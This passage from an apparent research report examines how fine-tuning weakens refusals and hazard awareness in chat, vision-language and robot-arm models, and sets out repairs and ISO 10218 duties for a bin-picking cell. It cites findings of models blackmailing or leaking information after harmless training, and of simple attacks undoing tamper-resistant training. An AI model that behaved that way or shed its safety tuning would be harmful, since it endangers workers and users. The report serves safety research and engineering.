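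| Model, on harmful web tasks | Refused | Completed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after | 8% | 62% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before fine-tuning | 3% | 14% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after | 13% | 57% | 30% |

Both models completed far more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, but for different reasons. Llama's completion rate on these tasks rose by 38 percentage points. About 24 of those points match the fall in refusals, and the other 14 come from tasks it had previously attempted but failed. Qwen refused more often after fine-tuning, and its harmful completions rose only because it had learned to use a browser.

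Whether fine-tuning destroys refusals or only adds skill matters for responsibility. Destroying refusals removes the provider's safety work, which somebody might restore. If fine-tuning only adds skill, the safety work was never there, and the model had looked safe because it couldn't complete harmful tasks well. On programming tasks, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash showed a clearer loss, with refusals falling from 20% to 3%. Refusals by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell only from 40% to 37%, but it still completed more harmful tasks.

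*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a milder, different effect from harmless demonstrations. Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on harmless examples of tool use, then tested it in scenarios designed to elicit information leaks or blackmail. The rate of such behaviour rose to 15.5% with one set of examples and 7.3% with another. In separate tests for scheming, the rate stayed at 0%.

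A model's refusals also depend on the form of its output, even before fine-tuning. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares answering a question about a picture with pointing to an object in it. On Asimov-2.0, a set of robot safety tests, the model refused 45.7% of harmful requests when it had to answer in words and 4.9% when it had to point. Pointing is closer to what a robot does, since an arm must locate an object before grasping it. A high refusal score in conversation may therefore be weak evidence of how the same model will behave when it controls a robot arm.

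The same study is also a reminder that fine-tuning can add safety. Training on refusals from other subjects raised the 4.9% to 68.9%.

### What happens inside a robot model

Vision-language models forget earlier abilities when they are trained on robot data. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the mismatch between the internet data a model first learned from and the later robot recordings. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) describes the resulting model as having largely lost its original abilities with pictures and words. Li and colleagues note that developers often limit the damage by freezing the visual encoder or tuning it only lightly, but Ferchau and colleagues needed to retrain the whole encoder to get useful work out of their robot arm.

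A factory might not notice that fine-tuning has made a model forget something that matters for safety. A model that forgot what metal parts look like would drop them or leave them in the bin, and it would fail the acceptance test. But the demonstrations keep reinforcing the knowledge the job requires. They don't reinforce the model's knowledge of human hands, so general forgetting could remove some of its safety behaviour while its performance figures improve.

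Only one of these robot studies tests the models' internal activity for knowledge of harm before and after robot training. For *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) wrote kitchen instructions, each with a harmful or harmless reason. In one, the speaker asks the robot to turn on the stove because the cat likes to sit there and should learn not to. They trained a "probe", a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to tell the harmful instructions from the harmless ones. Its score is the chance that it rates a random harmful instruction as more likely to be harmful than a random harmless one, so 1.00 is perfect and 0.50 is no better than guessing.

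When instructions stated the harm as a plain fact, the probe scored 1.00 on the two vision-language models, but 0.80 on OpenVLA-OFT and 0.83 on π0.5, the robot models built from them. Instructions that only hinted at harm produced larger drops of 0.27 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.20 for π0.5. Blunt threats remained easier to detect, especially in π0.5, where the score fell by only 0.03.

The robot models may still contain the information in a form that a simple probe misses. A classifier based only on which words occurred scored at least 0.97, so the perfect scores before robot training may partly reflect vocabulary. But vocabulary can't explain the fall in scores after robot training, because every model processed the same sentences.

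Karne and Balaji tested versions of the robot models that developers had already fine-tuned for a simulated kitchen. Their comparison therefore cannot show whether the loss happened during general robot training, which is the provider's work, or during the last round of tuning, which in a factory would be the integrator's.

### What the arms did

Karne and Balaji also tested the models in simulation. π0.5 completed 97.1% of the tasks with a harmless reason and between 95.4% and 96.6% of those with a harmful one. Even an outright statement of harmful intent made little difference. OpenVLA-OFT completed none of the tasks that came with a reason, whether harmful or harmless, although it completed the bare instruction in 19 of 20 attempts. The extra sentence had disrupted its performance, so its failure on the harmful requests is not evidence that it was safer.

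In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) controlled for this kind of clumsiness by pairing each harmless task with a dangerous one that needs nearly the same movements, such as placing a power bank on a cooktop instead of a tray. They fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of ten harmless tasks and compared early and late versions of each model. As the models got better at the harmless tasks, they also got better at the dangerous ones, which they had not been fine-tuned on. By the end, π0 completed 36% of the harmless tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones.

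The gap was also small on a real robot arm, a Franka Panda. Over 100 trials per instruction, π0's success rate was 46.0% on harmless instructions and 39.6% on dangerous ones. In a task that involved handing things to a soft mannequin standing in for a baby, the rates were 89% and 82%.

Chen and colleagues call this "hazard amplification". The term fits the outcome, but the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning removed any caution, because a model that can do very little early in training also does very little that is dangerous. The result resembles Qwen's in the browser. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on movements suppresses or bypasses safety knowledge in the vision-language part. In support, they note that Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model they used as an outside judge, caught every electrical and fire hazard in their scenes. It missed every risk to property. But the judge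 was a separate model from the ones inside the robots, so its results show that models of this kind can have such knowledge, but don't show whether π0 ever had it.

The same team shows that the choice of training data can reverse the result. When they added demonstrations of refusal, the real arm's dangerous completions fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, and its success on harmless tasks held steady. These figures don't measure how well such repairs last.

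Jang and colleagues tested whether six fine-tuned robot models would stay still when the instruction was blank, which is simpler than judging danger. In 200 simulated scenes per model, all six started to move every time, and five went on to complete some task in 30.5% to 94% of the scenes. They also told two versions of GR00T N1.7 to do things no robot could do, such as eat the cream cheese. The arms instead completed one of the tasks they had learned in 61% and 73% of runs. A robot arm in a factory cell might therefore keep picking if its instruction were lost.

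Jang and colleagues did not run the models before fine-tuning, so their result isn't evidence of lost safety behaviour either. The result fits the explanation based on the training data, which contain no instruction to wait.

### Counting finished tasks can hide danger

Most of these studies count a dangerous act only when the robot finishes it. In Jang and colleagues' study, SmolVLA completed a task in only 2.5% of scenes when given a blank instruction, but its gripper touched the stove first in 198 of 200 scenes. Those movements could injure a worker with a hand on the stove, but a count of completed tasks would leave most of them out.

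Chen and colleagues therefore also counted how often a robot reached the point just before the harm became hard to reverse. In the simulated task of pushing an object into a power socket, the model NORA finished slightly less often than the model VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%) but reached that point more often (62% against 46%). Counting only finished tasks would have wrongly ranked VLA-Adapter as the more dangerous of the two.

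Test results also depend on when the test begins. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) reports that several robot models left a prohibited task unfinished when they started from the beginning, but completed it when they took over halfway, with the object already in the gripper. People reach into bins while the arm is moving, so a test that begins with the arm at rest could miss unsafe behaviour in that situation.

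None of these measures records how fast an arm moves past a person, how close it comes or how hard it presses. A count of dangerous tasks can't replace those measurements, because a task such as picking a part out of a bin is safe in itself, and any danger in the cell comes from how the arm does it.

### Did the released model have any caution to lose?

Fine-tuning probably removes very little safety behaviour from today's popular open robot models. The models that Karne and Balaji tested output only movements and have no way to refuse. π0.5 is built on a pretrained version of the vision-language model PaliGemma that no developer had tuned to refuse in conversation. Karne and Balaji's probe picked up a by-product of learning from the internet. A factory that fine-tunes such a model has no purpose-built safeguard to remove, but it can give a model without safeguards the skill to do harm.

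The provider in the bin-picking example is different because it did train its model to slow down near hands. The experiments on chat models are a reasonable guide to what fine-tuning might do to that behaviour, since they started from safety-tuned models and used a loss of the same form. The table shows how far the evidence extends beyond chat models.

| Step | Status | What researchers observed |
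|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless text | Measured | More harmful answers (Qi and colleagues) |
| Teaching a chat model to see | Measured | More harmful answers (Qi and colleagues) |
| Teaching a language model to act on a computer | Measured, with gains in skill mixed in | More harmful tasks completed; refusals usually fell (Hahm and colleagues) |
| Teaching a vision-language model to move a robot | Partly measured | Harmful intent harder to detect inside the model (Karne and Balaji) |
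| Fine-tuning a cautious robot model for a factory | Assumed | No before-and-after test of speed, distance or force near people |
| More injuries in the cell | Assumed | Depends on the protective stop as well as the model |

The missing experiment would put a dummy hand in the bin and compare the arm's speed under the released model and the tuned one. However, the released model may be unable to control the factory's arm at all, as happened with the untuned π0 on Ferchau and colleagues' arm, and then there would be no baseline. The baseline would have to come from an arm the model already controls, in practice the provider's own. The integrator could then run the same test on the tuned model, but any difference might come from the new arm, gripper or camera as much as from the fine-tuning.

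Noetra's first release is a language model, so it belongs in the upper rows of the table, where the evidence is good. If Noetra trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, a robot company that then fine-tunes it to process images and control a robot should expect to lose some of those refusals. The company can check for this by giving the model the same requests before and after fine-tuning.

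## Can safety tuning be made to last, or be restored by the factory?

A robot company that finds such a loss can probably repair some of it by adding safety examples to its own training data. Preventing the loss is harder. Providers have methods for making a model resist later changes, but researchers developed them for language models, mostly to stop people from training dangerous knowledge back in. No one appears to have published a test of whether any of these methods keeps a robot arm cautious near people.

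### Training a model to resist change

In tamper-resistant training, the developer rehearses the damage before release. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes a well-known version called TAR. The developer simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning, measures how harmful the model has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would do less damage. In outline, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

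E[ L_harm(A(θ)) ] + L_ability(θ)

A(θ) is the set of weights after a simulated attack A, and E is the average over many attacks. The second term preserves the model's ordinary abilities. Another method, SEAM, aims to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. Simple attacks can still defeat such defences.

The protection has usually been short-lived. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier methods and found that further training could consistently undo them within several hundred steps. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken the best methods meant to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge.

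A factory's fine-tuning is much longer than that. If the factory records demonstrations at the same rate and pace as Ferchau and colleagues, 200 of them contain about 300,000 moments, and a single pass in batches of 32 takes more than 9,000 steps. The comparison is rough because an attacker trains on exactly what the safeguard blocks and a factory doesn't, but the ten unrelated examples show that fine-tuning can damage the safeguard even when nobody is attacking it.

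TAR could in principle suit the bin-picking cell better than it suits its original purpose. The provider would simulate an ordinary factory job instead of an attack, then measure how fast the tuned copy moves when a hand is in view. This would take a lot of computing and expertise. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate, and because earlier tests found that it damaged unrelated abilities. An integrator can't easily add this protection, but would benefit if the provider had already done so.

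### Filtering the original training data

O'Brien and colleagues achieved longer protection by removing documents related to biological weapons from the training data, then training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They flagged documents with a keyword list, and in one version a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged ones. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

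The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related biology text, more than ten times as long as earlier methods had lasted. That still isn't long for a determined attacker. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

The missing knowledge may not explain the model's resistance to tampering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that researchers could easily reproduce the apparent resistance in the unfiltered model by changing its parameterisation, meaning the way its parameters express the same calculation. Suppose a model has a single weight, w. If someone rewrites w as 0.1v and trains v instead, the outputs stay the same, but each training step changes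 w by only a hundredth as much. The model seems resistant until an engineer raises the learning rate, as an integrator might if the arm were learning too slowly.

Even if the resistance is real, filtering suits knowledge better than behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity.

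Moving fast near a hand is a tendency of this kind. It doesn't depend on rare facts, and the integrator's 200 demonstrations teach fast reaching directly. Filtering also can't teach a model to slow down, because it only removes data and the model has to learn this from examples. A provider could usefully discard recordings of arms rushing past people, but only before training the model.

### Publishing safety data and tests with the weights

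A provider that can't make its model's caution last could make it easier to restore by publishing the recordings that taught the model to slow down for a hand, along with the test that measured the result. Google DeepMind has done something similar for judgements about danger. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) released ASIMOV, a dataset with more than 500,000 situations and 2.9 million instructions in its training portion. AI models generated the dataset from sources such as hospital injury reports. People checked part of the test portion but none of the training portion, so a model trained on it may also learn the generating models' mistakes.

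The provider could also fine-tune copies of its own model on a few typical factory jobs before release and publish safety results from before and after. A model card might show that the arm slowed for a hand in 98 of 100 trials before fine-tuning on a picking job and in 60 of 100 afterwards. An integrator would learn much more from the second number. Developers rarely report tests like these, even for language models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

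Noetra could do this for its first language model without a robot. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common toolkit for testing language models after fine-tuning and other kinds of tampering. A robot model would require trials on real arms, and recordings from one arm might not transfer to another with a different gripper or camera. The provider's data would therefore give an integrator only a starting point for the repair.

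### Adding safety examples to the factory's own data

The integrator's simplest repair is to record the behaviour it wants to keep. In the bin-picking cell, the staff could add 40 demonstrations with a dummy hand in or near the bin, in which the operator slows or stops the arm. At the earlier pace, this would take less than 20 minutes of recording, plus time to set up the scenes. The training loss becomes

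L = L_picking + μ L_hand

where μ sets the weight of the new examples. A model that doesn't slow for hands now has a higher loss than one that does. If μ is too large, the arm may hesitate over an empty bin, so the integrator also has to check parts per hour.

There is some evidence that a small amount of data can help. Chen and colleagues nearly eliminated dangerous completions on a real robot arm by adding demonstrations of refusal. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) added 200 pictures to the training mix of a Gemini Robotics reasoning model. Each picture came with a physical rule, such as a weight limit, and worked reasoning about which objects satisfied it. After this training and reinforcement learning that penalized violations, the model broke such rules less often than any major model they compared it with. Its general accuracy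 at pointing to objects did not change significantly.

These experiments added safety behaviour, but neither measured how many examples a model would need to keep slowing near a hand after it is trained for a factory job. The integrator must also turn off any data-preparation step that deletes pauses, or it will lose the stops its staff recorded. If every recording shows the same orange dummy hand, the model may learn to slow for orange objects. The integrator therefore needs to vary the gloves, sleeves and lighting, and should keep at least one dummy hand out of training for the final test.

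### Restricting what fine-tuning can change

Another option is to freeze the parts of the model that matter most for safety. This takes one setting in many training programs and reduces the computing needed. Whether a robot arm still learns its job depends on the base model. Recent GR00T models worked well with the vision-language part frozen, but Ferchau and colleagues' arm became nearly useless. Freezing that part also leaves the action decoder free to change, so the model could recognise a hand and still not slow down. Using a small LoRA correction doesn't guarantee safety either, as Gulati and Raval found.

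A more precise method removes only the part of each training step that would alter safety behaviour. Let g be the step that improves picking, and let the columns of U be perpendicular directions, each of length one, that together cover every small weight change affecting the model's output on a set of safety examples. The integrator would apply

g′ = g − UUᵀg

The result, g′, lies in the null space of the safety examples, so a very small step in that direction leaves the outputs on those examples unchanged. The approximation becomes less accurate over thousands of steps, so the integrator would have to recalculate U. The method also offers no guarantee for scenes outside the examples.

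*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* reports success in language models with a related projection, which protects skills such as mathematics and coding while the developer trains for safety. The method needed only 40% of a public safety dataset. A factory would have to do the reverse, protecting safety while training for skills, and would need safety examples and an engineer who can modify the training code.

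### SafeVLA and constrained reinforcement learning

With imitation, someone has to demonstrate every behaviour the model should learn. In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions and receives rewards, so engineers can also attach costs to dangerous ones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this to a simulated household robot with wheels and an arm. They trained it to solve

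maximise J_r(θ) subject to J_c(θ) ≤ b

J_r is the average reward per attempt, and J_c is the average safety cost per attempt. Later events count slightly less in both. The limit b was 20% of the safety cost that remained after training for task success alone.

To solve this, the researchers turned the limit into a price, λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of [ −J_r(θ) + λ(J_c(θ) − b) ]

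After each round of training, the researchers changed λ, the weight on safety, in proportion to J_c − b, the amount by which the robot exceeded the safety limit. If the robot was over the limit, λ rose and the next round put more weight on safety; if it was under, λ fell and training shifted back toward the task. Keeping λ fixed achieved less task success for the same level of safety.

The robot incurred a cost of 1 for each of five kinds of event:

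- getting stuck or colliding in a tight corner
- hitting something it had seen earlier but could no longer see
- damaging fragile objects near the one it was handling
- knocking down something precariously placed, such as a knife on a table edge
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

The table gives the success rate and average safety cost for each task. The middle column shows results for FLaRe, a method that used reinforcement learning to train the same starting model for task success alone.

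| Task | Starting model | Trained for success only | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 43.0%, cost 13.5 | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 86.0%, cost 10.3 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 14.0%, cost 14.0 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

SafeVLA's total safety cost over the three tasks was 84% lower than that of success-only training, with no loss of task success. On the hardest task, success-only training tripled the starting model's safety cost, perhaps partly because a robot that gets further has more chances to hit things. In tasks designed to be impossible, SafeVLA's average safety cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for success-only training. The SafeVLA robot tended to explore cautiously and then stop.

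The hazards in the training scenes mattered as much as the mathematics. When Zhang and colleagues trained in simple one-room scenes without the designed hazards, the safety-violation score for finding an object rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and the success rate fell to 64.5%. An integrator that trained its robot in a simulation of an empty bin would probably have the same problem.

SafeVLA has serious shortcomings for factory use. None of its five costs concerns a person, and none measures force or speed. A broken glass and a fallen knife count equally. The constraint also applies only to the average cost, so rare violations can remain. If an integrator set a limit of 0.01 hand contacts per picking cycle, an arm that ran 1,000 cycles in a shift could touch someone ten times and still meet the limit. *VLSA* (2025) criticises this kind of training for having no hard limit while the robot runs, and proposes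 a separate constraint layer that needs no training.

Nearly all of the evidence comes from simulation. Zhang and colleagues also ran a pick-up task on a real two-armed robot and report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they give videos rather than failure rates. They don't report whether the learned safety behavior lasts through another round of fine-tuning, so an integrator would have to do the safety training last or repeat it after every change.

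Few small firms could manage that. SafeVLA used eight NVIDIA H100 data-centre processors and 15 to 25 million simulated steps per task. A real arm making two decisions a second would need almost three months of continuous practice to complete 15 million steps, and its collisions would be real. Unsafe behaviour usually fell below the limit within about a million steps, so a shorter run might provide much of the benefit, but someone would still have to build an accurate simulation of the bin, the gripper and people's hands. The licence for SafeVLA's data, code and models also forbids commercial use.

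Newer methods reduce some of these burdens. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, estimate from each camera image whether the robot still has a safe way to continue:

V(s) = max over π of min over t of γᵗℓ(sₜ)

Here ℓ is the safety margin in each situation, which is negative once something has gone wrong, and γ reduces the weight of later moments. V is the worst margin ahead if the robot behaves as safely as possible from now on. Where the estimate of V is comfortably positive, the model trains only for the task. Elsewhere, it trains only to get back to safety. Across five navigation and manipulation tests, this method reduced safety costs by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

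ShieldVLA also needs less labelling. An open vision-language model scores each image for things like distance to the nearest obstacle, and the developer supplies only one safe-or-unsafe label per attempt. *SafeDojo* (2026) replaces hand-built simulation with a learned video model that predicts the results of actions. NEDO's planned model for generating training data could eventually play a similar role for Japanese integrators, if it can produce realistic scenes of human hands near moving robot arms.

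### What a small integrator could manage

The table assumes a firm with one robot engineer, one workstation and no machine-learning researchers.

| Method | Who must act | Data, skill and computing | Feasible for a small integrator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant training | Provider | Simulated fine-tuning runs, research staff, a computing cluster | No |
| Filtering training data | Provider, before training | The full training data and a new training run | No |
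| Publishing safety data and tests | Provider | Recordings, a test rig, trial fine-tuning | Can use them, not replace them |
| Adding safety examples | Integrator | Dozens or hundreds of recordings, ordinary fine-tuning skills | Yes |
| Freezing parts of the model | Integrator | No extra data, less computing | Yes, if the base model allows it |
| Projecting training steps | Integrator | Safety examples, custom training code | Probably not |
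| Constrained reinforcement learning | Provider or large integrator | Simulation of the cell, defined costs, several data-centre processors | Not without outside help |
| Testing again after fine-tuning | Integrator | A dummy hand, speed and distance measurements, a few hours | Yes |

The integrator could also leave the model unchanged and add a software wrapper around it. In simulation, the wrapper in *SafeLoop* (2026) reduced the rate of hazards involving the robot's body from 22.9% to 5.7% with OpenVLA-OFT, and from 8.3% to 3.6% with π0.5. Fine-tuning can't erase a wrapper, but the integrator still has to test the two together, because the tuned model may move the robot in ways the wrapper's designers didn't expect.

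### Could a factory run ASIMOV on its tuned model?

ASIMOV is the best-known public test of semantic safety. The original version mostly asks whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation, such as slicing carrots on a mandoline without the guard. Jindal and colleagues' ASIMOV-2.0 has three parts:

| Part | Size | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 319 written scenarios | Identify the likely injury, its severity and the effect of a proposed action |
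| Video | 287 short clips | Judge whether someone is at risk and find the last moment to intervene |
| Constraints | 164 pictures | Point only to objects the robot may handle under a stated rule |

The leading models of September 2025, since superseded, identified the type of injury in 92% of written scenarios on average. GPT-5's accuracy was 40 percentage points lower on video. In the part of the test on constraints, models broke the stated rule in 39 to 75% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to intervene was off by an average of 0.75 seconds, long enough for an arm moving at one metre a second to travel 75 centimetres. Models small enough to run on a robot generally did worse.

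Later tests are closer to what robots do. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to a VLA and asks for human help when uncertain. In separate tests, Google found that its Gemini Robotics ER 2 model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only when the area was clear.

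An ordinary workstation can store the video part of ASIMOV-2.0, which takes up about 650 megabytes according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue. But the benchmark can't be used on the tuned model in the bin-picking cell, because that model outputs only movements and can't answer questions. A factory could instead test a reasoning model that gives the VLA its instructions, and a robot company could test Noetra's first language model before and after fine-tuning. Many of the scenarios come from hospital reports of everyday injuries, however, so a good score would be weak evidence of safety around bins and conveyors.

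The integrator needs the dummy-hand test for the arm itself. Some trials should begin mid-task, with the arm already moving and a part in its gripper. Staff would record the arm's speed and its distance from the hand, and repeat the test whenever they changed the model weights, the camera or the gripper.

The number of trials limits what such a test can establish. If the arm slows correctly in all n trials, the integrator can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, provided the trials resemble real use. That limit is 3% for 100 trials and 1% for 300, which take about two hours at 25 seconds each. But if a worker reaches into the bin ten times a shift, an arm with a 1% failure rate will fail to slow about once every ten shifts. The worker's protection therefore has to come from a safety function outside the model.

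## What do ISO 10218 and related standards require, and of whom?

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, covers what a robot's safety functions must do and how reliable they must be. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a new edition in two parts in February 2025. The standard is voluntary, but laws and contracts can make it binding. It sets detailed requirements for the robot maker and whoever builds the robot into a work cell, but neither part lists model suppliers among its intended users.

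### The robot and the cell

*Part 1: Industrial robots* (ISO, 2025) treats the robot as "partly completed machinery". When an arm leaves the factory, it has no tool, task or people working beside it, so its maker can't assess most of the risks of the finished installation. Part 1 therefore covers properties that every buyer depends on, such as mechanical strength, stopping functions and speed monitoring.

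*Part 2: Industrial robot applications and robot cells* (ISO, 2025) covers the finished machine. It defines a robot application as the robot with its gripper or other tool, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting equipment. Nelson Shea (2025), who leads the working group behind the standard, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the safeguards that make an application a robot cell need not include a fence. They can be laser scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions.

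ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot" from the new edition because only an application can be validated as collaborative. The same arm may be harmless holding a foam block and dangerous holding a blade. Similarly, a model provider can show that its model slowed the provider's own arm near people's hands, but it can't validate a factory's cell in advance.

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218. Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has a manipulator of at most 10 kg, moves no faster than 25 centimetres a second and exerts no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg object. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is Class II and needs more reliable safety functions. An arm fast enough to be useful for picking parts from a bin will nearly always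 be Class II.

### Duties follow the integration work

Many factories buy an arm, a gripper and a scanner and put the cell together themselves. Nelson Shea points out that the requirements in Part 2 apply to any company that does the integration. A factory that integrates its own cell therefore takes on the integrator's work under the standard, including the risk assessment and the user manual, though it may assume that Part 2 is meant for specialist firms.

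This also matters after the integrator has left. If the factory's own engineer records 50 more demonstrations, fine-tunes the model again and loads the result, that changes the application. The original integrator can't validate a change it doesn't know about, so the sensible reading is that the factory has to apply Part 2 to the change.

ISO gives less guidance to a factory that only runs a finished cell. Part 2 describes what the factory should receive from its integrator but doesn't regulate how the factory then uses the cell. The US version of the standard, R15.06, fills this gap. Its first two parts adopt ISO 10218, and the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an industry body, added a third part for users because ISO standards do not address them, according to Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*. A3 released the complete document on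 29 October 2025, according to The Robot Report. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) summarizes Part 3 as covering safe operation, risk assessment and the protection of personnel.

Nelson Shea expected the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 to be withdrawn in spring 2027. Noetra's first weights are due at about the same time, so any robot built on them should fall under the new edition.

### Assessing the bin-picking cell

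ISO 10218 relies on ISO 12100, a general standard for machinery, for its risk assessment method. The integrator of the bin-picking cell would start by defining the limits of use. For example, the arm might pick metal parts of up to 2 kg from one bin and lay them on one conveyor, with only trained adults entering the area. The integrator must also account for reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as someone reaching into the bin to free a jammed part without stopping the arm.

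The integrator then looks for hazards in production, cleaning, maintenance and the recording of new demonstrations. For example, the gripper could crush a hand against the rim of the bin. The arm could strike someone's head, or restart while someone is clearing a jam. A part could fall or have a sharp edge.

For each hazard, the integrator estimates how severe the injury could be and how likely it is. Likelihood depends partly on how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way in time. An integrator that watched the released model slow down for hands might conclude that a worker could usually pull away, but that estimate no longer holds once further tuning has removed that behavior. A sound estimate is based on the highest speed that the arm's hardware, or a monitored speed limit, allows.

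Next, the integrator reduces the risks in a fixed order. It starts with the design, for example by choosing a lower top speed, a gripper without sharp edges or a bin in which parts rarely jam. It then adds guards and protective devices, such as the scanner that triggers the protective stop. Warnings and training come last, only for the risks that remain, because they can't stop the arm.

To validate the finished cell, the integrator measures how long the arm takes to stop from full speed while carrying the heaviest part, walks into the scanner's field from every side, and confirms that the arm restarts only after a deliberate reset. Part 2 has an annex of about 35 pages on ways to verify and validate the design and its protective measures.

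Finally, the integrator writes the information for use. According to Nelson Shea, the factory should receive a handbook that explains the whole cell, its intended use, the limits of its movement, its installation and first set-up, and the training that workers need. For a cell with a learned model, the handbook should also identify the exact weights the integrator tested. Otherwise the factory can't tell whether the validation still applies to the cell it is running.

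### Do new weights reopen the assessment?

A new task, workpiece or gripper changes the application. So does new software that alters how the arm moves, because ISO counts the task program as part of the application and notes that risks vary with the programs. The published introductions and definitions do not mention neural-network weights, which do not fit the standards' older terms well.

In the bin-picking cell, the closest thing to a written program is the sentence "Pick up the next part", which never changes. The weights determine the path, speed and grip, so they function as a task program, and the assessment should be reopened when they change. Someone could argue instead that the weights are part of the robot's control, which ISO includes in its definition of the robot. Fine-tuning would then change the robot itself and bring the integrator closer to the position of a robot maker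 under Part 1. On either reading, the integrator cannot assume that new weights have no effect on safety.

Fine-tuning a robot's model has wider effects than adjusting a taught position. An engineer who moves one taught position knows which movement has changed, but one who changes 496 million parameters, as Ferchau and colleagues did with LoRA, doesn't. So although engineers in ordinary factories routinely adjust taught positions without a full assessment, that practice doesn't show that fine-tuning can go without one, even if a full assessment each time would be impractical for a factory that fine-tunes its model every week.

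How much the engineer has to review can still depend on what the original assessment assumed. If the protective stop, a monitored speed limit and a monitored boundary covered every serious hazard, the engineer mainly has to confirm that those settings are unchanged and that the arm doesn't handle parts in a new way. If the assessment relied on the arm's usual path or speed, the engineer has to measure them again.

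According to Hartmann and colleagues, Part 1 of the new edition provides for checksums on safety parameters such as speed limits. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so the factory can tell whether someone has changed a speed limit. This covers the safety settings but not the model, which usually runs on a separate computer. An engineer can also compute a checksum for the model's weights, but it would show only that they had changed.

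Part 1 also has a new cybersecurity section, which requires robot makers to assess threats and, where needed, authenticate users. Such measures could keep an outsider from swapping the weights, but they don't address an authorised engineer who accidentally weakens the model.

### How much distance does the arm need?

Under speed and separation monitoring, the arm slows or stops as a person approaches, so that it is at rest before the two can touch. The minimum gap is the protective separation distance. Part 2 now contains the rules for it in a binding annex; they previously stood in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from that specification:

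S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves before the robot arm stops. S_r is how far the robot arm moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C allows for the person's hand or arm reaching past the edge of the detection field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives numbers that can serve as an example. The person walks at 1.6 metres per second, and the arm moves towards the person at 1.0 metres per second. The system takes 0.2 seconds to react, and the arm then slows by 2.0 metres per second every second. The last three terms add up to 0.33 metres. Braking takes 1.0/2.0 = 0.5 seconds, so the person walks for 0.7 seconds and covers 1.12 metres. The arm travels 0.20 metres before it brakes and 1.0²/(2 × 2.0)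 = 0.25 metres while braking. With the 0.33 metres included, the total is 1.90 metres.

Now suppose that fine-tuning on fast demonstrations makes the arm quicker and everything else stays the same. For an arm speed of v metres a second, these numbers reduce to

S = 0.65 + v + v²/4

| Arm speed (m/s) | Person moves (m) | Arm before braking (m) | Arm while braking (m) | Margins (m) | Distance needed (m) |
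|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| 1.0 | 1.12 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.90 |
| 1.5 | 1.52 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 2.71 |
| 2.0 | 1.92 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 3.65 |

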